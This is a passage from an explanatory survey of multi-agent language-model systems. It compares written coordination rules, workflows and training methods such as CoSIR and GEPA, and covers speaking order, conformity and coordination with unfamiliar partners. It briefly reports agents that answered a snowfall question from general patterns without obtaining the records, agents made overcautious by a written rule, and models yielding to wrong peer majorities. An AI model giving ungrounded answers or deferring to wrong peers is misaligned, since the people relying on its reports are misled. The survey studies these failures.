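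But the right procedure can depend on the model. On three tasks, Li and colleagues told one agent in each group of four to argue against the others. Adding this dissenter raised accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% with GPT-4.1 but lowered it from 88.9% to 30.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer who switches models should therefore retest the rules.

The split-maze experiments of Davidson and colleagues suggest that a weaker model may need help only at the start. Most of the 32 models tested did worse with a copy of themselves than alone. In one failure, one Grok 3 agent gave coordinates with the row first while the other put the column first. A stronger model, o3, typically avoided such problems by using its first message to define its coordinates, state where the path began and ask for the missing cells. GPT-4.1-mini explained the map's symbols but proposed no coordinate system.

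Davidson and colleagues then let a stronger model write the first few messages before a weaker one took over, and this closed much of the gap. The weaker model could evidently continue a conversation that it would have started badly. A rule that fixed the coordinate system in advance might achieve some of the benefit for less money, but perhaps not all of it, since the stronger model's opening messages can also contain the first correct moves.

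### Comparing a repair with a rerun

All these experiments compare averages over many runs. Developers debugging a particular failure often just change a rule and rerun the failed task. Because results vary from run to run, the rerun may succeed even if the new rule had no effect.

Suppose the supplier pair has a 60% chance of getting any purchase right. Out of 100 purchases, it gets about 40 wrong. The developer adds a rule, reruns those 40 and finds that 24 now come out right. The unchanged pair would also have gotten about 24 of them right on a second try, so the result doesn't show that the rule repaired any failures. If the developer had also rerun the 60 successes, the unchanged pair would have gotten about 24 of them wrong.

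Luan and colleagues compared two fixes with plain restarts on the 536 failed runs in their study, all with the model deepseek-v4-flash. Each method got up to three tries. Restarting the task fixed 6.90% of the failures, asking the system to reflect on its mistakes fixed 4.29%, and adding a critic fixed 3.73%. Without the restarts for comparison, reflection might have looked like a modest success. The researchers also reran 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 reruns failed.

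A correct answer can also hide an unrepaired fault. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. They never obtained the weather records. After a restart, the system used general historical patterns to answer 30%, which happened to be the accepted answer.

To control for chance, Luan and colleagues built software that records every model reply and tool result. It can replay a failed run exactly up to a chosen step, make one change there and let the agents continue. They added a monitor that watches for problems, such as an agent repeating itself or acting against its own plan, and gives an instruction suited to the problem. A single attempt fixed 20.15% of the failures, nearly three times as many as three restarts did. Intervening at a random step without such guidance fixed 3.73%, so the replay alone doesn't explain the gain. The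 results don't show whether choosing the right step or giving the right instruction mattered more.

This is evidence that deepseek-v4-flash could have avoided some failures with a well-timed instruction, without further training. Four out of five failures remained, and preventing those might require a better instruction, a better model or information that the agents could not get.

### Testing both remedies together

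Showing that a new rule helps doesn't show that training wouldn't, or vice versa. To find out how the two remedies combine, a developer can test the old and new rules with both the original model and the trained one. The developer should use the same tasks for all four combinations, and these should be tasks that the rule writers haven't seen and that weren't used in training. The success rates in this table are invented.

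| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 40% | 55% |
| New rules | 60% | 62% |

By themselves, the new rules add 20 points and training adds 15. If the gains simply added up, the combination would score 75%. It scores 62%, and the shortfall is called the interaction:

interaction = 62 − 60 − 55 + 40 = −13 points

Training adds only 2 points once the new rules are in place, and the new rules add only 7 once the model is trained. The two remedies largely replace each other here, presumably because they fix many of the same failures. A developer who has already adopted the new rules would have little reason to pay for training. For a developer whose agents must deal with outsiders, where the new rules can't apply, the top row is the relevant one, and there training adds 15 points.

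A positive interaction would mean that each remedy works better with the other. For example, if the new rules required a message format that the original model couldn't produce, each remedy might add 5 points alone, while both together might add 25. A developer who compared only the old system with the fully revised one would see the 25-point gain but couldn't tell what produced it.

The developer should also measure how well one agent does with the whole task, because a low ceiling on the team's score can produce the same pattern. Suppose a single agent scores 65% in the invented example. The rules then close four-fifths of the 25-point gap, and training closes three-fifths. Even if the two remedies acted independently, together they would leave a gap of only 25 × 1/5 × 2/5 = 2 points, and the team would score 63%. Checking which tasks each remedy fixed would show whether they fix the same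 failures or whether few failures remain for the second to fix. In both cases, the second remedy adds little on these tasks.

Measuring an interaction takes many more runs than measuring a simple gain, because the result is affected by random error in all four scores. With 100 independent runs per combination, the margin of error on the −13 is about 19 points, so the true figure could be zero. With 400 runs per combination, the margin is about 10 points. Giving every combination the same tasks and comparing the results task by task would usually reduce the margin further.

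The rules a model trained under also matter. A model trained under the old rules may have learned to volunteer every fact in its first message, which is useless or even disruptive if agents already enter those facts on a form under the new rules. A fair test of combining a retrained model with new rules would include a second model trained under the new rules.

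## Training and redesigned workflows tested on the same tasks

Few studies have tested old and new rules with both original and trained models. But some have tested training and a redesigned workflow on the same tasks, so developers can compare their gains and costs. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*. They trained small open models with a method called CoSIR and compared them with untrained models in two workflows.

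### A practice game with a divided table

CoSIR's practice game is a simplified hidden profile. Software fills in a table that rates four options on five attributes as −1 for poor, 0 for average or +1 for good. The option with the highest total is the right choice, and the software discards any table with a tie for first place. Two to four copies of the model each receive some of the ratings and discuss them for several rounds. In 45% of the games, the ratings that every copy starts with favor a wrong option, much as the two quotes favored Northgate.

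The agents write ordinary sentences, such as "Option A is good on safety." A parser, made of fixed rules and a copy of Qwen3-8B with no additional training, turns each message into a list of claimed and requested ratings. The software uses these lists to track which ratings each agent has seen or heard and to calculate how much each message helped.

To do so, it uses a Bayesian evaluator, a program that calculates how likely each option is to be the best, given what one agent knows. The evaluator starts with every possible table that has a single best option and treats them all as equally likely. It then removes the tables that contradict the agent's ratings. If K(i) stands for what agent i knows, the probability that option y is best is

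P(y | K(i)) = remaining tables in which y wins / all remaining tables

There are about 3.5 billion ways to fill in 20 cells with three values, but a shortcut gives the exact answer without listing them.

### What a message is worth

Surprisal measures how far an agent is from being sure of the right option, which is written y*. It equals −log₂ P(y* | K(i)), so an agent that gives the right option a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2 bits. At 1/2 the surprisal is 1 bit, and at certainty it is zero. Team surprisal adds up the agents' values:

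Φ(K) = −Σ log₂ P(y* | K(i))

Suppose only the first of three agents has the information that Option A is good on safety. When it sends this to the other two, the probability each assigns to the right option rises from 1/4 to 1/2. Their combined surprisal falls from 4 bits to 2, so the message is worth 2 bits.

The actual reward is lower. Listeners randomly miss 30% of ordinary messages during training, so the software multiplies the 2 bits by 0.7. It also deducts 0.01 for each rating an agent states, so an agent loses a little by repeating something everyone knows. An agent earns nothing for stating a rating it neither received nor heard, even if the rating is true, and inventing one brings a further penalty of 0.04.

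An agent can also earn a reward by asking a question. The evaluator calculates how much a truthful answer would reduce the team's surprisal and gives the credit without waiting for a reply. If the second agent had asked about Option A's safety first, the question would have earned 2 bits, provided the first agent was sure to get another turn. An agent that leaves an answerable question unanswered loses 0.10 each time it speaks.

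To reward agents for using what they hear, the software has each agent privately choose one of four options and add up the known ratings for each option. The agent's score is the evaluator's probability for the chosen option plus the fraction of totals that are correct. An agent can therefore score well with a wrong choice if the evidence so far supports it.

At each turn, the model writes 16 alternative messages. The evaluator scores them all, and the software picks one at random to continue the discussion. Training then adjusts the probability of the words that stated a rating or asked a question. This largely avoids the credit assignment problem, because a remark like "Go ahead" no longer shares the reward for a useful fact in the same discussion.

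### Results on seven other tasks

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B-it, which have 4 to 8 billion parameters. They tested each model in four other ways:

- The untrained model worked under each task's usual rules.
- With Theory-of-Mind prompting, an untrained agent privately described its teammates' beliefs before writing each message.
- With TalkHier, a workflow introduced in *Talk Structurally, Act Hierarchically* (2025), an untrained agent drafted each message, received a review and revised the draft.
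- With outcome-only training, the model played the same practice games as in CoSIR but learned only from the team's final result.

None of the seven test tasks appeared in training. Two were HiddenBench and the split puzzles of Sun and colleagues. In SILO-BENCH, agents compute a result from data divided among them, and in SplitQA, they connect facts from separate documents. Einstein Puzzles test reasoning with divided information. The other two tasks involve less teamwork. In MathChat, a model solves math problems with a program that runs tools for it, and in BenchForm, it gives one answer after seeing its peers' answers. Each task is scored out of 100, for a maximum total of 700. The table gives the untrained total and the change from it, averaged over four test runs.

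| Model | Untrained total | Theory-of-Mind prompting | TalkHier | Outcome-only training | CoSIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 352.60 | +1.57 | +12.06 | +11.12 | +31.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 333.17 | −13.95 | −11.42 | +1.74 | +24.70 |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 208.02 | −19.55 | −4.50 | +3.06 | +27.92 |

CoSIR had the highest total with every model, and it raised the average score on all seven tasks. Its gains average about 4 or 5 points per task. Based on the published standard deviations, the standard error of its total gain on Qwen3-8B is about 7 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. TalkHier's 12-point gain on the same model has a similar standard error and could be noise. These standard errors reflect repeated tests of one trained model, and a second training run might give different results.

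About a third of the Qwen3-8B gain came from HiddenBench, the task most like the practice game, where accuracy rose from 64.2% to 75.0%. On SplitQA, which requires a free-form answer, the gain was 2.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 0.4 for Qwen3-4B. The trained habits seem to carry over to new tasks, but they help less when the task is less like the game.

The redesigned workflows beat training in some cases. TalkHier led on BenchForm with all three models, scoring 56.8 against CoSIR's 53.1 on Qwen3-8B. Its review step may help there by letting the agent reconsider before following its peers. Theory-of-Mind prompting led on SILO-BENCH with Qwen3-8B. Both workflows lowered the total score for the two smaller models, perhaps because those models write poor reviews and guess poorly about their teammates. If so, workflows might compare better on stronger models, but no known test applies CoSIR to a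 model larger than 8 billion parameters.

Advocates of redesign can also object to the workflows chosen for comparison. Chen and colleagues didn't test the rules that had worked best in other experiments, such as the discussion protocol that Li and colleagues wrote for HiddenBench and the four clauses of Sun and colleagues. On the split puzzles, CoSIR added 3 to 5 points, while the clauses had added about 4 or 8, depending on which of Sun and colleagues' figures is right. The two studies used different models, so this doesn't settle which remedy is better, but it shows that the workflows in the table may be weaker than other redesigns.

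With Qwen3-8B, outcome-only training did no better than TalkHier and scored about 21 points below CoSIR. Training was therefore not enough by itself, and most of CoSIR's advantage came from scoring individual messages. Part of the difference may come from the number of comparisons, since CoSIR learned from 16 alternatives at each turn and outcome-only training learned from whole discussions.

### What training changed and what it left alone

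On HiddenBench, training raised the share of private facts that agents disclosed from 68.5% to 74.3% with Qwen3-8B, from 24.5% to 33.9% with Qwen3-4B, and from 9.9% to 15.3% with Gemma. In one task, a team had to choose a warehouse for storm relief. One untrained agent knew that lightning had destroyed a site's generator and another knew which site had a full staff, but neither mentioned it. All four agents chose a building that had lost half its roof. In the trained team, agents shared both facts in the first round, and everyone chose the fully staffed site. Chen and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, and the average improvement was smaller. Even after training, Gemma agents left about 85% of their private facts undisclosed, whereas software that copied the facts into the opening messages would have disclosed them all.

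To see which failures remained, the researchers had GPT-5-mini use the MAST categories to label conversations from three of the tasks. The table gives the percentage of conversations with each kind of failure, pooled across the three models.

| Failure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Any specification or system design failure | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Repeating steps | 85.1 | 85.6 |
| Not knowing when to stop | 18.5 | 22.4 |
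| Any coordination failure | 67.8 | 62.0 |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 36.4 | 32.0 |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 26.3 | 22.8 |
| Withholding information | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| Any verification failure | 58.8 | 53.5 |

Training mostly reduced the failures it had targeted, such as not asking and not listening. Withholding information was an exception, but the judge labels whole conversations, so it may miss a rise in the number of facts shared. Specification failures stayed at about 88%, and nearly all of them involved repeated steps. The test rules probably contributed, because HiddenBench and SplitQA discussions ran for five rounds even if the agents agreed earlier. Ending the discussion once every agent has reported might remove much of the repetition without training.

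### Training a model inside its workflow

In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing all four combinations. They used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on math and programming problems, in three workflows. In the first, a generator writes an answer and an evaluator can send it back for another attempt. In the second, three agents answer separately and an aggregator settles on a final answer. In the third, an orchestrator makes a plan, three workers write solutions and a synthesizer combines them. The table gives accuracy on the math problems for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Each trained workflow had separate weights for each type of role.

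| Setup | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 25.9% | 49.9% |
| Generator and evaluator | 28.7% | 57.6% |
| Three voters and an aggregator | 31.2% | 50.9% |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesizer | 32.1% | 55.5% |

The workflows added 3 to 6 points without training, and training added 24 without a workflow. The interaction, calculated as before, is about +5 points for the generator and evaluator, −4 for voting and −1 for the orchestrator. Each trained setup comes from a single training run, so the first two figures are at most suggestive and the third is not even that. If those two are real, training made the evaluator more useful and voting less useful.

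The single agent's 24-point gain was in solving math problems, and no agent had to share facts, so these figures don't show that training beats rules at coordination. When Zeng and colleagues put the model they had trained as a single agent into every role of the untrained workflows, it matched or beat the trained voting and orchestrator teams. For those two designs, a developer could train one agent to solve problems and then add the workflow.

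Only the generator and evaluator learned something together that a single agent did not. The software cut off answers at 5,120 tokens, and the evaluator learned to send cut-off answers back to the generator, which learned to finish them on the next attempt. But a developer could have written much of what the evaluator learned as a fixed rule. With the two larger models, retrying every cut-off answer worked about as well as using the trained evaluator. Giving the single trained agent a higher token limit also closed most of the gap between it and the pair with those models.

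### Rewriting instructions instead of weights

Advocates of redesign most readily cite a comparison involving GEPA, a program that automatically improves a system's instructions. Applied to the supplier agents, GEPA would run a few practice purchases and give a language model the transcripts and feedback such as "the order ignored $7,000 of inspection." The model would then propose new instructions for one of the agents, perhaps telling it to state any cost missing from a quote. GEPA tries the change on a few purchases and keeps it if the score improves. It also keeps every version that does best on at least one practice task, even if that version's average score is low, so that it doesn't discard promising ideas.

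*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with reinforcement learning by GRPO. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B in the same pipelines. GRPO used 24,000 practice runs on each task.

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's budget of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
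| PUPA (delegating work without revealing private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME-2025 (competition math) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average, and most of that lead came from the two search tasks. In those tasks, a good instruction can tell the model to search for what the first document left out instead of repeating the question. GRPO scored higher on AIME, where a short instruction is unlikely to supply the missing mathematical skill.

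GRPO may also have stopped too early. It changed the HotpotQA score by one point and made IFBench slightly worse, and other projects have used up to hundreds of thousands of runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that rewriting instructions works better with few runs than that it would still do better after longer training. GEPA's model also received explanations of what went wrong, while GRPO received a numerical score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that an advantage with few runs may come from richer feedback. CoSIR's results fit this explanation, since its detailed rewards beat a single final score even though both versions changed the weights.

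Later results with GEPA vary widely by task. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports that it raised a DeepSeek model's score from 85.2% to 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of math problems. Much of the improvement apparently came from telling the model exactly how to format its answer. In *p1* (2026), GEPA barely changed the scores of two small Qwen models on mixed reasoning problems. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), GEPA failed to make Qwen3-8B endorse users' actions about as often as people do, finding no better instruction in about 8,000 scored attempts.

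GEPA may be more elaborate than it needs to be. According to a DAIR.AI summary, *Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) matched or beat GEPA with fewer runs by repeatedly revising a single prompt. Chang and Chen also found that GRPO's advantage depended on the task. No known study has repeated the comparison between GEPA and GRPO on a 2026 frontier model.

Like the joint-tuning studies, the GEPA experiments used pipelines with a fixed order. They are a fair test of requested rules against training, but not of enforced rules or open discussion.

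### Paying once or paying for every use

Training takes a lot of compute at the start and little afterward, while a workflow with extra steps takes more compute on every run. One CoSIR training run took about 15 hours on two Nvidia H100 processors and four Intel Gaudi 2 accelerators. The trained model still needs one call per turn, while Theory-of-Mind prompting needs two and TalkHier needs three. A HiddenBench discussion has four agents and five rounds, so its 20 calls become 40 with Theory-of-Mind prompting or 60 with TalkHier. Total compute rises by a smaller proportion because the final votes, in which the model can reason at length, stay the same.

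If cost were the only difference, training would pay for itself after N uses, where

N = cost of training / extra cost of the workflow per use

If a training run costs $300 and the workflow adds 2 cents to each discussion, training breaks even after 15,000 discussions. A manufacturer that places 20 orders a day would reach that number in about two years, and a marketplace that handles 5,000 a day would reach it in three days. These prices are invented, and they leave out the cost of the engineers who build the practice game and test the result, which may be far more than the cost of the computing time.

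The quality of the decisions can matter more than either bill. The supplier pair's mistake cost $3,000, so preventing one such order would pay for this training run ten times over. A workflow or a single added sentence would also pay for itself if it prevented the mistake.

A developer who changes models has to pay for training again, whereas instructions carry over more easily. When Agrawal and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 Mini the prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, its average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Some rewritten instructions also lower the running cost. The MATH-500 prompt instructed the DeepSeek model to give only the final answer after its reasoning, which cut the average output from 1,104 tokens to 727.

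Training is also quick only in comparison with larger projects. The 15-hour figure applies to models that fit on a few processors, and nobody has published a comparable figure for training a frontier model this way.

### Trained habits and unfamiliar partners

CoSIR's seven tasks test whether trained behavior carries over to new problems, but not whether it works with other models, because every discussion used copies of the same trained model. *MARSHAL* (2025), which trained language models through self-play in two-player games, also reports gains in other multi-agent systems, but success on new tasks doesn't show that a model can work with models it wasn't trained with.

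The worry comes from research on game-playing agents. When a problem has several equally good solutions, partners need a convention, such as everyone driving on the right. Agents that train together can settle on conventions that outsiders don't share. Researchers test for this by comparing agents' scores with their training partners (self-play) to their scores with separately trained agents (cross-play).

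Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied this in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another limited hints. Agents trained through self-play, by playing with copies of themselves, developed conventions that did not carry over to new partners. In other-play, an agent practices with versions of itself that swap interchangeable labels, such as the colors of the cards. A convention like "red means discard" stops working when red might become blue, so the agent learns conventions that depend less on arbitrary labels. Agents trained this way scored higher with separately trained partners than self-play agents did.

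In the cooking game *OvercookedV2* (2025), self-play agents learned to signal by placing an ingredient on the middle counter. With unknown partners, some stopped moving or kept delivering the wrong recipe. Other-play helped in most kitchens, but scores stayed far below those from self-play. But *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that agents trained to avoid conventions fail with partners that use them.

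Not every shared task produces this problem. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five training runs did about as well with one another as with their own copies. Driving may leave less room for private codes than a card game does. Language models may also cope better with unfamiliar partners than the older agents. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 at Hanabi when playing with its own copies, and o4-mini averaged 11.3 with its own. Teams that mixed the two models scored between those averages, although the paper calls this result preliminary.

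A shared language doesn't guarantee a shared convention, however. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which Alice sees either a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can turn a light on or leave it off for free, or pay 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Removing the wall therefore guarantees 5. If p is the probability that both agents read the light the same way, relying on it earns an average of

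10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

which beats 5 only when p is above 75%. With no agreed code, p is closer to 50%, and the light earns nothing on average.

Frontier models often relied on the light anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural signal for dog. Newer models were not reliably better. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. The mismatch over what the light meant arose even though these models had not practiced the game through self-play.

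CoSIR's agents are probably less likely to develop private codes than the cooking agents, because they earn a reward for a rating only if the parser can read it, and the parser never changes during training. They may still have learned subtler habits, such as waiting for a partner to volunteer a fact because their copies usually do, even though an outside broker's agent might never do so.

Hayler and colleagues found that a written rule could help agents coordinate with unfamiliar partners. When told to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention, the agents consistently removed the wall. The rule reduced failures in six of nine games with Grok 4.1 Fast and five of nine with GPT-5.2. An automatic search loosely based on GEPA found a shorter version that worked even better with Grok 4.1 Fast. Independent developers would have to agree to use the same text, which is easier than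 training their models together but still requires the broker's cooperation. The handwritten rule also made agents too cautious. They kept choosing the safe option in games where partners could have worked out a convention as they played.

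## Turn-taking and roles

Every team of agents has a speaking order, even if its developer never chose one. In the supplier pair, the purchasing agent spoke first only because the harness called it first, so the quality agent read a recommendation for Northgate before writing anything of its own. Swapping the two calls takes a minute, and rewriting an agent's role takes little longer. Both changes can alter a team's decisions, but experiments have isolated the effect of speaking order much better than the effect of roles.

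### Four ways to allot turns

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974) studied recordings of spontaneous conversation and described three rules people follow to take turns, which *Who Speaks Next?* (2024) summarizes. If the current speaker picks someone, for example by asking them a question by name, that person has the right and the duty to speak next. If the speaker picks nobody, anyone else may start. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue.

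A language model produces text only when the harness calls it, so the developer has to decide which model the harness calls. Developers usually pick one of four arrangements.

- In a fixed order, the agents answer one after another, and each reads everything that came before.
- With simultaneous answers, no agent sees another's answer until all of them have finished.
- With a chair, one agent or a piece of ordinary code picks the next speaker after each message.
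- With free messaging, agents write to one another whenever they like while they work, as the CooperBench agents did.

A chair needs to know who has something to add. Language models are good at the related task of predicting who will speak. *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction* (2026) found that they predicted the next speaker in recorded meetings better than people did, without sound or video. Choosing who should speak is harder. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) reports that GPT models predicted well when the last speaker had named someone, but fell short when anyone could speak next. In that case, a person's reason to speak is often a thought that doesn't appear in the transcript.

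A chair in the supplier case would have the same trouble, because it couldn't tell from the messages that the quality agent's files contain an inspection cost. The harness could privately ask every agent whether it has anything to add, but this would require an extra call per agent per turn.

### How the first answer spreads

In a fixed order, the first answer becomes part of every later prompt:

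input to agent i = task + answers of agents 1 to i − 1

When agents answer in turn, the second agent may treat the first answer as evidence, which is sensible if the first agent is usually right. The third agent then sees two matching answers and may count them as two pieces of evidence, although the second agent only repeated the first. Economists call this an information cascade.

If three agents each get 70% of questions right alone and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote over their private answers is right 78.4% of the time. If the second and third agents adopt the first agent's answer, the team is right 70% of the time, and its unanimous vote looks more convincing than it should. Copies of one model share many mistakes, so private answers usually help less than this in practice.

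In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured how much a model gains from speaking first. Each team had one strong agent and two copies of a weaker model. They tested ten such pairings from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral families, including GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash. The agents answered 798 multiple-choice questions. They spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, with the strong agent either before or after both weak agents, and then voted.

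The researchers also had each model answer every question alone. They measured the strong model's influence using the questions where the two models' solo answers differed and the team's final answer matched one of them. Influence is the share of those questions on which the team's answer matched the strong model's.

| Setup | Accuracy | Strong agent's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 41.3% | |
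| Strong model alone | 62.3% | |
| Strong agent last | 66.4% | 58.8% |
| Strong agent last, told to be less agreeable | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Same, with weak agents told to be more agreeable | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| Strong agent first | 68.8% | 79.8% |

Moving the strong agent from last to first raised its influence by 21 points but accuracy by only 2.3, and both differences are statistically significant. About 45% of the questions counted toward influence, so the move changed the winner on roughly 9% of all questions. Accuracy presumably rose by less than that because the weak agents were right on some of these questions and neither side was right on others.

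Telling the strong agent to resist its partners recovered most of the lost accuracy. Putting it first in the turn order worked slightly better and needed no new instructions, but a developer has to know which model is stronger. Making the strong agent more agreeable was the worst choice and cut accuracy by 5.1 points. Giving the strong agent more influence didn't always help. Accuracy fell when the weak agents also became more deferential, so they had probably been contributing something useful. The teams beat the strong model alone in every row, but they used twelve messages per question while it used one, so the extra compute may explain their lead.

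Speaking order doesn't always favor the first speaker. In a study that Xu and colleagues cite, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rearranged ready-made opinions within an agent's prompt and found that later ones had more influence. In a live debate, the first speaker also influences what the others write, though this effect can fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six speaking orders of a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. All the agents leaned toward an opinionated first speaker in the early rounds, but by the closing remarks their attitudes were usually the same whichever agent had opened.

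### The loan committee and the claim about topology

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues go much further in a May 2026 position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They argue that whether a multi-agent system is safe and fair depends on its "interaction topology", and not on how large or how well aligned its models are. Interaction topology is their term for who sees whose output, in what order, and how the system combines the results.

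Their evidence comes from a simulated loan committee. The researchers combined 12 names, 5 credit scores, 4 visa statuses, 3 incomes, 4 ages and 2 loan sizes into 5,760 applications. One model played a consumer advocate, a data scientist, a regulator and a risk manager. In the sequential version, each role read the application and all the earlier opinions, and the last role made the binding decision. In the parallel version, the four roles judged separately, and a fifth call to the model, acting as a judge, made the decision. The table shows the share of applications the committee approved.

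| Model | Lowest order | Highest order | Range in points | Parallel with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (24 orders) | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59.0 | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (24 orders) | 71.5% | 93.2% | 21.7 | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (8 orders) | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21.5 | |

With the 70B model, reordering the same four roles changed the outcome for at least 1,250 applicants. Approval was lowest when the risk manager spoke first and highest when the data scientist did. The last role had the formal right to decide, but the first role's outlook influenced the result more. Risk managers also read phrases from earlier roles such as "slightly elevated but acceptable" as warnings, and denials rose by 23% compared with neutral wording of the same data.

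These results justify the paper's practical advice to test a committee in several orders before relying on it, but not the claim that safety and fairness don't depend on the models' size or alignment.

The range across orders was nearly three times as wide with the 3B model as with the larger ones. The paper's main text gives narrower ranges, about 28 and 14 points, but the larger models still varied less. In the parallel version, the 3B judge approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and all the others, so its decisions were almost useless to a lender. The 70B judge approved 75% of applicants with low scores and 90% of those with high scores. Switching from the sequential to the parallel version raised the 3B model's average approval rate by 17 points but lowered the 70B model's by 1.4, so the effect of the structure depended on the model.

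Bajaj and colleagues have better support for the narrower claim that larger models follow one another more. Agents running the 3B model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors, while those running the larger models agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1%. Agreement may be high partly because capable agents read a simple application the same way, but the low correction rate is harder to explain that way. Still, the models that followed most were less sensitive to order, so more copying doesn't necessarily make the outcome less stable.

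The experiment can't test the effect of alignment because every run used standard instruction-tuned models with the same role prompts, and none compared a better aligned model with a worse one. The results show that agents with the same alignment can reach different decisions when their order changes. A model trained to judge each application on its evidence might still be much less sensitive to order. The models date from 2024, and no known rerun uses a 2026 frontier model.

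### Giving way to a wrong majority

BenchForm, one of the test tasks for CoSIR, isolates one part of this process by scripting the other agents' answers. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), six scripted agents answer each of 3,299 multiple-choice questions before the model under test does. The setup copies Asch's conformity experiments, in which people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer.

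In one version, all six peers give the same wrong answer. In another, they are right for five rounds and then wrong, which tests misplaced trust. A third reverses that order to test misplaced doubt. The table shows how many questions a model answered correctly alone but then got wrong with the peers.

| Model | Peers wrong | Peers right, then wrong | Peers wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
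| Qwen2 72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |

Within each family, the larger model gave way to wrong peers much less often. This is direct evidence against the idea that model scale hardly matters, because the speaking order and the peers' answers were the same for every model. It doesn't quite contradict the loan experiment, since a scripted wrong answer may be easier to resist than a well-argued opinion from a capable partner. The last column measures learned distrust of peers rather than conformity, since it shows models rejecting their peers' correct answers.

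Llama 3 70B's error rate also depended on the structure of the discussion. In the doubt version, it fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when only three of the six peers agreed. In the trust version, it rose from 33.9% after one earlier round with its peers to 44.4% after five.

Weng and colleagues then tried asking the model to double-check its answer. This cut errors caused by misplaced trust from 44.4% to 22.8% in Llama 3 70B, but raised them from 30.5% to 45.0% in Qwen2 72B, because Qwen2 tended to join the majority when it reconsidered. A persona that encouraged independent thinking had a smaller effect but helped both models. All 11 models in the study are from 2024 or earlier, and frontier models of 2026 may behave differently.

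Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found similar differences with live partners. Their agents worked on puzzles in which some characters always lie, others always tell the truth, and one may do either. Under the same rules, when the majority started out wrong, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up with the right answer 34.4% of the time and one running GPT-5-mini 30.0%. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was only 3.6% in one of its teams.

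According to the study's summary, order had little effect. This means the order in which the agents discussed the characters, so the finding doesn't conflict with Xu and colleagues, who changed the order in which the agents spoke.

### Collecting answers before discussion

A harness can prevent the first answer from influencing the others by collecting all the answers privately. The developer can then take a vote without discussion, which beat debate in the comparisons that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected, or let the agents discuss their answers after the first ones are recorded.

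The argument for stopping is partly mathematical. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) builds on a theory in which plain debate makes the agents' beliefs a martingale, meaning that their expected next value equals their present value. If an agent gives the right answer a 60% chance, discussion might raise this to 70% or lower it to 50%, but the average stays at 60%, so debate doesn't bring agents closer to the truth on average.

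The paper proposes two changes to the protocol. The first selects a more varied set of opening answers, so that the right one is more likely to be among them. This gives the debate a better start but doesn't alter the martingale. The second has agents state their confidence and give more weight to confident partners. If confidence tracks accuracy, beliefs then drift toward the right answer. The two changes beat both plain debate and majority voting on six benchmarks. However, they depend on calibrated confidence, because a confidently wrong model would pull its partners toward the wrong answer.

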